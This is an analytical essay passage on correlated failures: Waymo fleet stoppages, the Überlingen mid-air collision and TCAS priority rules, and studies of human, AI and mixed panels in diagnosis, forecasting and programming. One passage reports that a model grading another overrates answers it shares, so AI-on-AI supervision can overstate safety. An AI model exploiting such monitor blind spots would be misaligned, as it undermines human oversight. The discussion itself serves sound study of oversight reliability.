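Repairs also tend to address the last failure. On 4 July 2026, months after Waymo had changed how its cars handled dark traffic lights during power cuts, dozens of them stalled in San Francisco in the traffic after a fireworks show. Several ran out of charge and had to wait for tow trucks, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. The earlier change could not help cars with empty batteries. One resident spent two hours in the jam, but the crowds would have caused heavy traffic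 anyway, so it is unclear how much of the delay was Waymo's fault.

Shared repair works best when a fault appears in a few cars before it affects the rest, as with the flooded road. It protects much less when the first incident already involves the whole fleet. In San Francisco and Wuhan, the repairs could only prevent another stoppage.

### Comparing the harm

The two stoppages caused little known physical harm. Wuhan police reported no injuries, and the harm officials described in San Francisco was mainly delay. But those accounts might miss harm to a patient waiting for the delayed ambulance.

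Human drivers cause harm every day. According to the California State Assembly, about 40,000 people die on American roads each year, which is roughly 110 a day. Based on its crash record, Waymo appears to have avoided about 55 serious crashes over its first 271 million miles. The two stoppages would have to have caused far more harm than anyone has reported to cancel that benefit.

A rough calculation suggests that this holds for much larger failures. If automation prevented half of American road deaths, it would save 20,000 lives a year, and a failure that happened once a decade would have to kill 200,000 people to cancel the gain. Nobody has shown that automation would prevent half of all road deaths, but if it prevented only a tenth, such a failure would still have to kill 40,000 people.

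Fleet stoppages are therefore a weak reason to prefer human drivers if the aim is to reduce average deaths. They matter more for the risk of rare, very large losses and for who bears the harm. The people waiting for the ambulance or the firefighters in San Francisco had not chosen to ride in a robotaxi, and they needed help on a day when the emergency services were already busy.

### A city with one fleet

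San Francisco had about 1,000 Waymo cars in December 2025, and most other vehicles could still move when those cars stopped. The stopped cars would be harder to get around if nearly every car belonged to the same fleet.

In another invented example, a failure stops one robotaxi in ten at random places. Every street has a single lane with 20 cars in it, and one stopped car blocks it. An ambulance has to drive along ten streets to reach a patient.

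| Robotaxis in the failing fleet, as a share of all cars | Cars that stop | Chance that all ten streets are clear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.1% | 82% |
| 10% | 1% | 13% |
| 100% | 10% | Less than one in a billion |

Real streets often have room to pass, so these chances of getting through are too low. But one blocked point can close a whole street, so a stoppage that is only a nuisance today could close a city's roads if the fleet were much larger. Tow trucks would face the same blocked roads as the ambulance.

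This calculation is the same whether the cars outside the failing fleet have human drivers or belong to other robotaxi companies. Ten separate companies could therefore provide much of the protection against a failure like the one in Wuhan, if they did not share software or a communications network. They would provide less in a blackout if all their cars relied on remote assistants at junctions where the traffic lights were out.

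A single fleet also has an advantage in an emergency. After the mayor's call, Waymo told its cars to pull over and then returned them to their depots in groups. A mayor could not expect thousands of human drivers to all follow such an order. New California rules require companies to clear their cars from an emergency zone within two minutes of an order, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

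Since July 2026, companies must also answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. That would have prevented the 53-minute wait, but it does not limit how long a car may wait for a remote assistant, so hundreds of a company's cars could still be stuck in a queue. Companies must now report when several of their cars become immobilised at once. Before that, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of such cases only from social media and the news.

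In August 2026, California's Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion despite the blackout, after asking the company about its procedures for major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had cited the blackout in a protest against the expansion, warning that stopped cars could block buses and trolley tracks. The commission ruled the protest outside the scope of its review because the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for road safety, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

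### An earthquake

Koopman called the blackout "a preview of what will happen when there's an earthquake", according to Axios. An earthquake could disable the traffic lights and the mobile network together. Waymo could then not warn its fleet, and Smith notes that the cars would receive no remote help without wireless communication.

An earthquake would also create many different problems for the cars, such as a fallen wall, a cracked bridge or a crowd in the road. During the blackout, one instruction about dark traffic lights could have helped hundreds of cars, but the company could not resolve all the problems after an earthquake with one message. There would also be too many for its assistants to handle one at a time.

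The safest response is probably for cars to make more decisions themselves, including how to get out of the way when they lose contact. A draft Chinese standard completed in June 2026 would require cars to be able to act reasonably on their own when communication is unstable or remote help fails, according to 数智研究社. That would address both the queue in San Francisco and the suspected cause in Wuhan, but it would remove a human check in the situations that engineers have found hardest to test.

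After an earthquake, human drivers can block roads by panicking, crashing or abandoning their cars, but they can also improvise without a network connection. That ability could fade if most residents relied on robotaxis and stopped driving. Smith recalls that in late 2024 an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation, which the government has since disbanded, recommended studying how a loss of skills or workers could affect evacuations.

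## The Überlingen mid-air collision

Drivers who improvise after an earthquake may help one another, but pilots on a collision course need to act on the same plan. On the night of 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. The cargo crew was following an automated instruction to descend. The passenger jet's crew had an automated instruction to climb, but descended because a human air traffic controller had told them to. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the events almost second by second in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

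### How TCAS pairs two aircraft

Both jets carried TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, which works without equipment on the ground. It sends radio queries to other aircraft and uses the replies to calculate, once a second, when each will be closest. At high altitude, if two aircraft are going to pass too close, a recorded voice warns the pilots about 48 seconds before their closest approach. About 35 seconds before it, the voice gives a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend.

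TCAS chooses the instruction by simple rules. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), it projects the results of a standard climb and a standard descent, picks a direction, and then compares the possible instructions in that direction. The computers in the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew always gets "climb" and the other "descend". Near Überlingen, the cargo jet (a Boeing 757) was about 50 feet lower than the passenger jet (a Tupolev 154), so the cargo crew got "descend".

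TCAS only advises pilots, who have to fly the manoeuvre themselves. The standard instruction calls for a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute and is designed for pilots to react within five seconds. In the time available, each aircraft would have moved about 700 feet vertically, leaving roughly 1,400 feet between them. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, confirmed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS.

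### The last minute

The Tupolev was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and the Boeing from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Both were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic. |
| 43 | The controller began telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. |
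| 36 | TCAS instructed the Boeing crew to descend and the Tupolev crew, which had just begun its descent, to climb. |
| 29 | The controller repeated the instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledged it. |
| 22 | TCAS instructed the Boeing crew to descend faster. |
| 19 | The controller told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was ahead to the right. It was ahead to the left. |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reported its TCAS descent, but the controller did not hear the message. |
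| 8 | TCAS instructed the Tupolev crew to climb faster. |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. |

In the Tupolev, a co-pilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The captain replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The controller's second call then ended the discussion.

The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls because the co-pilot had gone to the lavatory. He began the descent within about two seconds of the instruction. The crew could not report the descent sooner because the controller and the Tupolev crew were using the frequency. When the Boeing's crew did report it, an Airbus crew was calling the controller on another frequency.

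Neither crew could have relied on sight, because in the dark the pilots could see each other's lights but could not judge height or distance until the last few seconds.

### Two good plans that failed together

The controller gave the Boeing crew no instruction, so for them, following the controller would have meant staying level.

| | Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | Tupolev follows the controller and descends |
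| --- | --- | --- |
| **Boeing follows TCAS and descends** | Safe separation | Collision |
| **Boeing follows the controller and stays level** | Tupolev probably passes about 700 feet above | Tupolev passes about 1,100 feet below |

The 1,100 feet is the height the Tupolev had lost by the time of the collision. The 700 feet is a rough estimate based on the standard rate of climb. The BFU likewise concluded that the controller's instruction would have prevented the accident if TCAS had not reacted.

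Either plan would have worked if both crews had followed it. Coordinated avoidance is a weakest-link system, since one crew that acts on a different plan can cancel the other's manoeuvre. Suppose each crew independently follows TCAS with probability q and otherwise follows the controller. In an encounter like this one, the aircraft collide if the Boeing crew follows TCAS and the Tupolev crew doesn't:

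probability of collision = q(1−q)

This probability is zero if all crews follow TCAS or all follow the controller. It peaks at 25% when crews are equally likely to follow either, and is still 9% when 90% of them follow TCAS. So when few crews follow TCAS, persuading some more to follow it can make such encounters more dangerous.

The controller's plan was sound, but his independent judgment removed the protection TCAS offered, whereas a second bank's independent opinion could rescue a sound shop. The BFU assumes that the Tupolev crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. If so, his instruction turned a near miss into a collision, though he could not have known which TCAS advisories the crews had received.

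The two plans conflicted partly by chance. TCAS decided which aircraft should climb and which should descend based on a height difference of about 50 feet. If the Tupolev had been slightly lower than the other aircraft, TCAS would probably have told its crew to descend, as the controller did.

### The controller's night

Two controllers were on duty in Zurich, which handled this part of German airspace, but one had gone to rest about 20 minutes before the collision. Managers had tolerated this practice for years, although official procedures did not provide for it.

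The remaining controller worked at two desks with separate radio frequencies and radar screens set to different scales. He was also guiding the delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen and kept trying to phone the airport, but technicians had switched off the main telephone system for maintenance and the backup was faulty.

The maintenance had also disabled a visual alarm that would have alerted the Zurich controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. He did not know it was off. A separate audible alarm sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it. Controllers in Karlsruhe had seen the danger on their own system more than two minutes ahead and tried eleven times to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

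The controller would have had to give his instruction a minute earlier to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. Two other staff members in the room might have helped, but nobody had explained their roles to the controller. Skyguide, the company that ran the centre, accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

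### What the crews had learned

The Tupolev's flight manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction. But it also described watching for other aircraft and obeying controllers as the most important ways to avoid collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which pilots could take to mean that the controller came first. Rules from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, let pilots use their best judgment.

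The Tupolev crew had studied TCAS in class and in a parked aircraft, but had never practised with it in a simulator. The Boeing pilots had practised in a simulator, but their exercises did not include a controller who contradicted the system, so their correct response is only weak evidence that they would have obeyed TCAS in the Tupolev crew's place.

Three countries objected to parts of the investigators' conclusions in statements printed with *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*. Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, wanted more emphasis on failures by the Zurich centre's management. Switzerland wanted the report to list the Tupolev's descent below its assigned 35,000 feet as a further cause. The planes collided 110 feet below that level, so they might have narrowly missed each other if the Tupolev had levelled off in time.

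Russia argued that the Tupolev crew could not follow TCAS because the aircraft was already at 35,500 feet, with traffic reported above it. But it was still close to 36,000 feet when TCAS first told the crew to climb. The argument is stronger for the second instruction, which came eight seconds before the collision. Russia also argued that the Boeing crew had heard the controller and could have avoided the Tupolev. But the controller's first call ended just as the Boeing captain got his own TCAS instruction, and BFU thinks he probably did not take in what the call meant.

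### Why TCAS did not reverse its instructions

Version 7 of the software, which both aircraft used, could already reverse an instruction if a crew went the wrong way, but only under several conditions. For example, the aircraft that had started higher had to be more than 100 feet below the other. The designers made the conditions strict because pilots might stop trusting a system that often changed its instructions. The Boeing and the Tupolev descended at nearly the same rate, and the encounter did not meet the conditions.

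Engineers had developed CP 112, a change to this rule, before the accident. When Eurocontrol simulated the encounter with CP 112, TCAS reversed its instructions, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing crew had then climbed. TCAS version 7.1, which Aviation Metric describes as the current worldwide requirement, can reverse its instructions when one crew does not follow them.

A reversal leaves the disobedient crew on its path and moves the other aircraft out of the way. This protects people better than a plan that works only if everyone follows it, but one crew must still change direction within seconds.

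### Who has priority now

In October 2002, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller contradicts it, unless following it would be too dangerous. Under current ICAO procedures, an active TCAS instruction takes precedence over the controller, according to *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026). Under this rule, the Tupolev crew would have been right to begin descending when the controller first called, but would have had to climb as soon as TCAS told it to, regardless of the controller's second call. The Swiss regulator, BAZL, gives pilots the same rule in *Resolution advisories* (2025).

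Ranking either TCAS or the controller first would prevent this kind of conflict, so the formula q(1−q) gives no reason to prefer TCAS. In practice, TCAS is the better choice because it coordinates both aircraft and recalculates every second, whereas the controller's radar picture was updating every 12 seconds. It also intervenes only after the controller's normal separation of aircraft has failed.

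The rules in 2002 already prohibited controllers from redirecting an aircraft once its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre. That rule depended on a busy controller hearing a radio message, so the BFU also recommended sending TCAS instructions to controllers automatically.

### How often crews comply

Pilots still often fail to follow TCAS. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data to assess responses over nine million flight hours. They counted 38% of instructions as followed. In another 58%, the aircraft moved in the opposite direction or climbed or descended too slowly. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of pilots and controllers, puts the share that went in the opposite direction at 34%. By 12 seconds after the instruction, results were much better, but pilots were still not following almost a third of the instructions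 correctly.

If two crews responded independently at these rates, both would follow TCAS at first in only about 14% of encounters (0.38²), and after 12 seconds in a little under half. The other encounters would not necessarily be close to disaster, because a slow climb, which the study counts as a failure, still adds some distance, and one aircraft can often avoid another that flies straight on. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* cites simulations in which TCAS made a collision about eight times less likely even when only one of the two aircraft had it. Moving opposite to the TCAS instruction is more worrying, because it can cancel a correct response by the other crew.

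*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* did not examine why pilots failed to comply with TCAS instructions, so it cannot show how often a controller's instruction was the reason. It found that an average of 50 aircraft a day flew with TCAS in a mode that gives warnings but no instructions.

Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* promotes two technical aids, one of which links TCAS to the autopilot. If the autopilot flies the manoeuvre, compliance no longer depends on a startled pilot reacting correctly within five seconds. This may be the best argument for more automation here, since pilots' responses were still unreliable after more than a decade of mandatory TCAS and despite a clear order of priority.

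### Priority with people still flying

An instruction from the controller a minute earlier would have kept the aircraft apart without TCAS, and a crew that understood the order of priority would have climbed. The collision therefore does not show that aircraft would be safer without pilots or controllers. Air traffic does not need every participant to be automated, as road junctions do when computers assign each car a time slot, but people and machines must follow one rule when their instructions conflict.

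Giving TCAS priority also has limits, because the system issues no climb or descend instructions close to the ground. *AIRHILT* (2025) notes that this restricts its use against runway conflicts. Pilots and controllers have to prevent those collisions by other means.

The rule was also easy to write because TCAS has a narrow task. It tells pilots to climb or descend for less than a minute, and they return to the controller's instructions once the danger has passed. An AI agent that gave advice on routes, weather and fuel for a whole flight could be wrong in many more ways. Giving such an agent final authority would be much riskier, and one accident involving a simple advisory system is not evidence for doing so.

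## Diagnoses, forecasts and programs from human, AI and mixed groups

Near Überlingen, a second opinion was dangerous because one crew acted on it while the other followed TCAS. Second opinions are safer when someone can compare the answers before anyone acts, as doctors, forecasters and programmers often can. Researchers have tested human, AI and mixed groups in all three fields.

### Doctors and language models on the same cases

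*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on cases with known answers. Doctors had submitted 40,762 answers to these cases, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

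The doctors and models never conferred. The researchers put them into panels afterwards and combined their lists with a points system. A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight based on that doctor's or model's accuracy on other cases. The panel's answer was the five diagnoses with the most points.

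| Who made the list | Cases where the correct diagnosis was missing |
| --- | --- |
| One doctor | 49% |
| One AI model | 34% to 54%, depending on the model |
| Five doctors | 22% |
| One doctor and the best model | 24% (missing from both lists) |
| Five doctors and the best model | 15% (missing from both lists) |

The last two rows follow from how often the models listed a diagnosis that the doctors had missed. They are the lowest error rates a combined list could reach, because pooling cannot add a diagnosis that no doctor or model suggested. So at best, one doctor with the best model does about as well as five doctors.

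Mixed panels did better than panels of only doctors or only models. Adding the best model to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor. The panel of all five models outperformed 85% of the doctors on the cases they had answered, but adding one doctor still improved it. Even the weakest model, which did worse than the average doctor, usually improved a panel of doctors slightly.

Doctors could help models that were more accurate than they were, because the two didn't always miss the same cases. When a model missed the correct diagnosis, one doctor listed it 30% to 38% of the time, and a panel of five doctors did so 55% to 65% of the time. One doctor listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, and would have done equally well on the cases the model missed if their errors were independent. So some cases are hard for both, and the figures imply an error correlation of about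 0.3 between one doctor and the best model.

When both were wrong, two models named the same disease more often than a doctor and a model did. A mixed panel therefore spreads its points for wrong diagnoses over many diseases, while points for the correct one add up.

The cases were text only, and the platform's editors may have chosen them for their teaching value, leaving out routine and very difficult ones. Zöller and colleagues therefore regard the improvement as an upper bound for real clinics. The models are also old, and adding doctors helped the best model least, so people would probably add less to today's models. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* adds that a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee the best treatment.

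### A vote among three

A simple majority vote shows how much the make-up of a panel matters. Suppose each case has a right and a wrong answer, and each of three members is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

If three members who are each wrong in 20% of cases all give the same answer in 60% of cases and err independently in the rest, every pair has an error correlation of 0.6. The majority is then wrong in 20% of the cases with a shared answer and 10.4% of the others, or about 16% overall (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10.4%).

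| Panel | Majority is wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Three independent members, each wrong 20% of the time | 10.4% |
| Three such members with an error correlation of 0.6 | 16.2% |
| Three copies of a model that is wrong 20% of the time | 20% |
| Two copies of that model and one independent doctor | 20% |
| One copy and two independent doctors, each wrong 30% of the time | 17.4% |

Adding one doctor to two copies of a model cannot make the panel more accurate, because the copies always outvote the doctor. A panel of two doctors and one copy can be more accurate than the model alone, even if each doctor is less accurate than the model. If each doctor is wrong with probability d, the majority is wrong with probability 0.6d² + 0.4d, which is below the model's 20% whenever d is below one third.

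Zou, Liu and colleagues, in *Balancing Humans and Machines*, derived the best ratio of people to machines from the error correlations within and between the two groups. For a group of five classifying images, the best ratio was two people to three machines. On one of their two sets of images, they used neural networks trained on people's answers in place of people, so the exact ratio is less convincing than the general method.

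### Betting on whether research will replicate

Prediction markets combine opinions through prices instead of votes. *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2023) used them to forecast whether social science findings would replicate, meaning that a new study would confirm them. Traders could buy a contract that paid $1 if the finding replicated and nothing if it didn't. A price of $0.70 is a forecast of a 70% chance of replication, which has an error of 0.30 if the finding replicates and 0.70 if it doesn't.

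The automated traders were much simpler than language models. Each traded only on papers that resembled one from an earlier replication study, based on 41 features such as the reported statistics, the authors and the journal. If a new paper wasn't similar enough for any of the traders, there were no trades and the price stayed at 0.50.

In the pilot, 33 graduate students joined the agents in markets on 12 findings. The average error was 0.497 in the mixed markets and 0.552 in the agent-only markets, but the difference was not statistically significant. A price of 0.50 always has an error of 0.50, so the mixed markets did barely better than no trading, and the agent-only markets did worse.

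On their own, the agents made no trades in five of their 12 markets. In the seven where they did trade, adding people reduced the average error from 0.59 to 0.47. In the other five, human trades changed the price enough to draw agents into four, but the average error across the five mixed markets was 0.53, slightly worse than with no trading.

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test with 97 researchers and 30 findings, five from each of six fields. Three of the fields also had human-only markets.

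| Field | Average error, people only | Average error, mixed | Average error, agents only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychology | 0.378 | 0.523 | 0.528 |
| Economics | 0.414 | 0.411 | 0.452 |
| Sociology | 0.536 | 0.424 | 0.472 |
| Political science | – | 0.386 | 0.480 |
| Education | – | 0.488 | 0.458 |
| Marketing | – | 0.490 | 0.430 |

Across the three fields with all three versions of the market, the average error was 0.443 for people, 0.453 for mixed markets and 0.484 for agents. With only 15 findings, the gap between people and mixed markets is far too small to be meaningful. The sociology result is also uncertain, because the published table gives one finding a human-only price of 0.23 but labels it as predicted to replicate. If the correct price was 0.77, the human-only error in sociology falls to 0.428.

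Mixed markets did worse than agent-only markets in marketing and education, and much worse than human-only markets in psychology. Their prices were on the correct side of 0.50 for 16 of the 30 findings, compared with 17 for agent-only markets. Chakravorti and colleagues' conclusion that mixed markets consistently matched or outperformed the other two kinds is therefore too favourable.

The agents also added little information about individual findings. Their prices were between 0.61 and 0.76 for all 30 findings, although only 17 replicated. In the mixed markets, each agent had $500 to spend, while a person had $25 per market, and the agents sometimes moved a good human forecast toward their usual price. For one psychology finding that failed to replicate, the price was 0.17 with people alone, 0.71 with agents alone and 0.57 with both.

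The results therefore provide little evidence about markets with today's language models. Chakravorti and colleagues cite research in which groups of language models matched or nearly matched human forecasting crowds.

### Pairs of programs

Engineers have long hoped to make software more reliable by running two independently written programs side by side. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues tested this idea in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (July 2026). They took old human-written solutions to three programming exercises and had 14 language models write thousands more. A pair failed a test only if both programs failed it.

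The researchers measured how many times more often a single program failed than a pair. They compared groups of programs with the same average failure rate, and lowered that rate step by step by removing the worst programs. The exercise below, 3n+1, asks for the longest number sequence that a simple rule produces. At this stage, a single program failed one test in 10,000 on average.

| How the researchers chose the pair | Times less often the pair failed |
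| --- | --- |
| Two human-written programs | 168 |
| Two AI-written programs | 3,345 |
| Two programs at random from the combined pool | 561 |
| One human-written and one AI-written program | 6,342 |

Pairing a human-written program with an AI-written one gave by far the best result, whereas drawing both from a mixed pool was much worse than using AI programs alone. Random draws produce many pairs of two human-written programs, which fail together most often. If people wrote a share h of the pool, the failure rate of a random pair is

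F = h²F_HH + (1−h)²F_AA + 2h(1−h)F_HA

where F_HH is the rate for two human-written programs, F_AA for two AI-written ones and F_HA for one of each. With an equal mix and the measured rates, a random pair would fail about 610 times less often than one program, close to the actual 561. About 91% of its failures would come from the quarter of pairs in which people wrote both programs.

Lowering the human share barely helps. According to the formula, random pairs fail least often when people wrote about 2.4% of the pool, but that is only 1% less often than pairs of AI programs. Above about 4.8%, random pairs fail more often than AI pairs. Requiring each pair to have one human-written and one AI program nearly halves the failure rate compared with two AI programs. Someone who installs a mixed system should therefore decide who backs up whom, rather than just keep a certain number of people.

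### Why two sources can beat independence

Some tests are harder than others, so programs from one source tend to fail the same ones. Write θ for the share of a source's programs that fail a given test. If two programs come from the same source, they both fail with a probability of

average of θ² = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The variance cannot be negative, so such a pair never does better than two programs with independent failures. Eckhardt and Lee published this result in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller later extended it to programs from different sources. In their version, a covariance replaces the variance, and it is negative if tests that are hard for one source tend to be easy for the other.

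Suppose half of all tests contain very large numbers and the other half contain negative numbers. Half of the human-written programs fail on large numbers and none on negative ones, while the AI-written programs do the reverse. Programs from either source fail 25% of tests on average. Two human-written programs fail together on an average of 12.5% of tests, compared with 6.25% if their failures were independent. A human-written program and an AI-written one never fail the same test.

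Similarly, in the 3n+1 exercise, about 43% of the human-written programs failed on each of 3,725 difficult tests, out of 5,000, but only about 2.5% of programs from commercial AI models did. For some groups of programs, mixed pairs did even better than they would have if their programs had failed independently.

In another exercise, programs had to determine whether one number divides the factorial of another. When a single program failed one test in 100,000, pairs of one human-written and one AI-written program failed 407 times less often, compared with 212 times for two human-written programs and 119 times for two AI-written ones. Mixed pairs were again the best, but if failures had been independent, pairs would have failed 100,000 times less often than single programs, so even programs from different sources shared many failures.

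The largest factors are unreliable because they depend on a few flawed programs in a pool where most pass every test. The exercises are also short and simple, and the human solutions were written before AI assistants existed. A programmer who uses an AI assistant today may make some of the same mistakes as the AI.

Programs written only by AI can also differ from one another. When the researchers paired an AI program in C++ with one in Java, the pairs failed about 44,000 times less often than single programs in the 3n+1 exercise. At the same level of reliability, pairs of AI programs from the general pool failed 4,790 times less often. On this exercise, using two languages reduced failures by a larger factor than adding a human author did.

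### How much models' mistakes overlap

A group could also combine models from several companies for votes and backups, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* suggests that this helps less than one might expect. On a test with up to ten possible answers per question, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Coming from the same company raised the overlap by only two to seven percentage points on the two question sets, so most of the overlap was also present between models from different companies.

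The same study simulated 20 employers that each chose a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants at random and independently, all 20 would have rejected only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of them. Some of the 20% may be weak candidates whom every good employer should reject.

Shared errors also make AI models worse at checking each other's answers. When one model graded another, it tended to overrate less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. A company that uses one model to supervise another could therefore overestimate how safe the system is.

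Choosing models for their differences slightly reduces the errors they share. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, September 2026) compared 38 models by how well their answers to the same open-ended prompts compressed together. Texts with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together. Models with less similar answers by this measure also shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions.

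The researchers then used the measure to select groups of five models that were as different as possible. When these groups answered by majority vote, they got 11.4 of every 100 questions wrong, compared with 12.7 for other groups whose individual models were equally accurate. Tieman and Markou suggest that the gain was small partly because current models differ little from one another.

*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) directly compared a second model with people. Groups tried to guess a hidden word, and each guess received a score for how close its meaning was to that word. A new player took over every ten guesses and saw the previous player's best guess.

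| Group | Average best score |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 only | 64.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash only | 65.3 |
| Both models | 72.8 |
| People and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 |

Mixed groups also beat groups of people, although the human groups had caught up by the last rounds. Gemini mostly searched close to the best guess so far, while people tried more distant words when that guess was poor. Adding a second model improved results about a third as much as adding people did. But players in this game can make bad guesses without penalty and immediately see from the score which ideas are good, while a patient cannot try ten treatments that way.

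### When people make AI's answers worse

Zöller and colleagues combined answers by a fixed rule. In many workplaces, a person instead sees the AI's answer and decides what to do with it, which often works less well. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone.

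Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations performed 0.23 standard deviations worse on average than the better partner alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. Combinations tended to outperform the better partner when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. This pattern makes sense if people can't reliably tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, because they then lower accuracy when they change answers that were right.

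The comparison sets a high standard because it assumes that someone knows in advance whether the person or the AI is better. A combination can fall short of that standard and still do better than an unaided person. But it is the right standard for deciding whether to automate completely, since the alternative to a mixed system may be the AI alone.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer review that AI agents update automatically as experiments appear, also reports a shortfall, of 0.35 standard deviations. Its confidence interval, from 0.18 to 0.52, overlaps with the earlier one, so it doesn't show that the shortfall has grown.

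Medical studies show that people can lose much of a good model's benefit by using it badly. *RareLens* (2026) reports a test of rare-disease care in which the AI alone completed every step correctly in 21.3% of cases, doctors with the AI in 10.0% and doctors alone in 0.8%. The doctors therefore improved by less than half as much as they would have by accepting all the AI's answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, who scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

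*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) compared teams that checked whether published social-science results could be reproduced. Teams of people assisted by AI did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without AI.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* argues that Vaccaro and colleagues' result is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In a reanalysis, human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that told participants whether their answers had been right. AI explanations were associated with better results when participants also got this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. Other differences between the studies could explain these patterns, but the patterns fit the commuting game, in which people quickly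 learned to use the road that the agents avoided.

### Keeping the answers independent

The doctors in Zöller and colleagues' panels answered without seeing the models' responses. If they had looked first, they might have adopted some of the models' mistakes, and the panels would have lost part of their advantage.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, gives an example from laboratory safety. A researcher who notices 80% of hazards works with an AI that notices 70%. If they miss hazards independently, both miss only 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. But Radpour warns that errors become correlated when people defer to the AI uncritically. If the researcher stops looking and relies on the AI for a share k of hazards, the total share missed is

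0.30k + 0.06(1−k)

When k is above 58%, this is more than the 20% that the researcher would miss alone. A helpful second check can therefore make a laboratory less safe if people rely on it too much.

Advice can also improve each person's decisions while making the group's worse. Suppose doctors are independently wrong in 30% of cases, a model is wrong in 20%, and each doctor adopts the model's answer in a random half of cases.

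| Who decides | Wrong without the model | Wrong with the model's advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One doctor | 30% | 25% |
| Majority of three doctors | 21.6% | 19.2% |
| Majority of 11 doctors | 7.8% | 17.2% |

The advice helps one doctor and a panel of three, but it more than doubles the error rate of a panel of 11. When the model is wrong, each advised doctor is wrong 65% of the time, so a large panel will nearly always be wrong too. In this example, large panels have this problem once doctors adopt the model's answer in more than about 29% of cases. A hospital that tested the model with one doctor at a time would see the improvement but not the harm to large panels.

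Experiments have found the same conflict between individual and group results. According to Chakravorti and colleagues, Fügener and colleagues showed in 2021 that AI advice can make individuals more accurate but reduce the benefit of combining many separate judgments (the "wisdom of crowds"). Li and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance improved individual pieces of creative writing but made them more alike.

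People can also lose their independence without direct advice. In interviews for the pilot study of replication markets, several participants said they had reconsidered their forecasts when the price moved the other way. Agents had helped set that price, so a human trader who followed it was partly copying the agents.

One remedy is to have people write down their own answer before they see the AI's. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports on five junior specialists who worked this way. After seeing the AI's suggestions, they corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses, but they also sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. Recording the first answer preserves an independent opinion that a panel can still count, although it does not prevent such mistakes.

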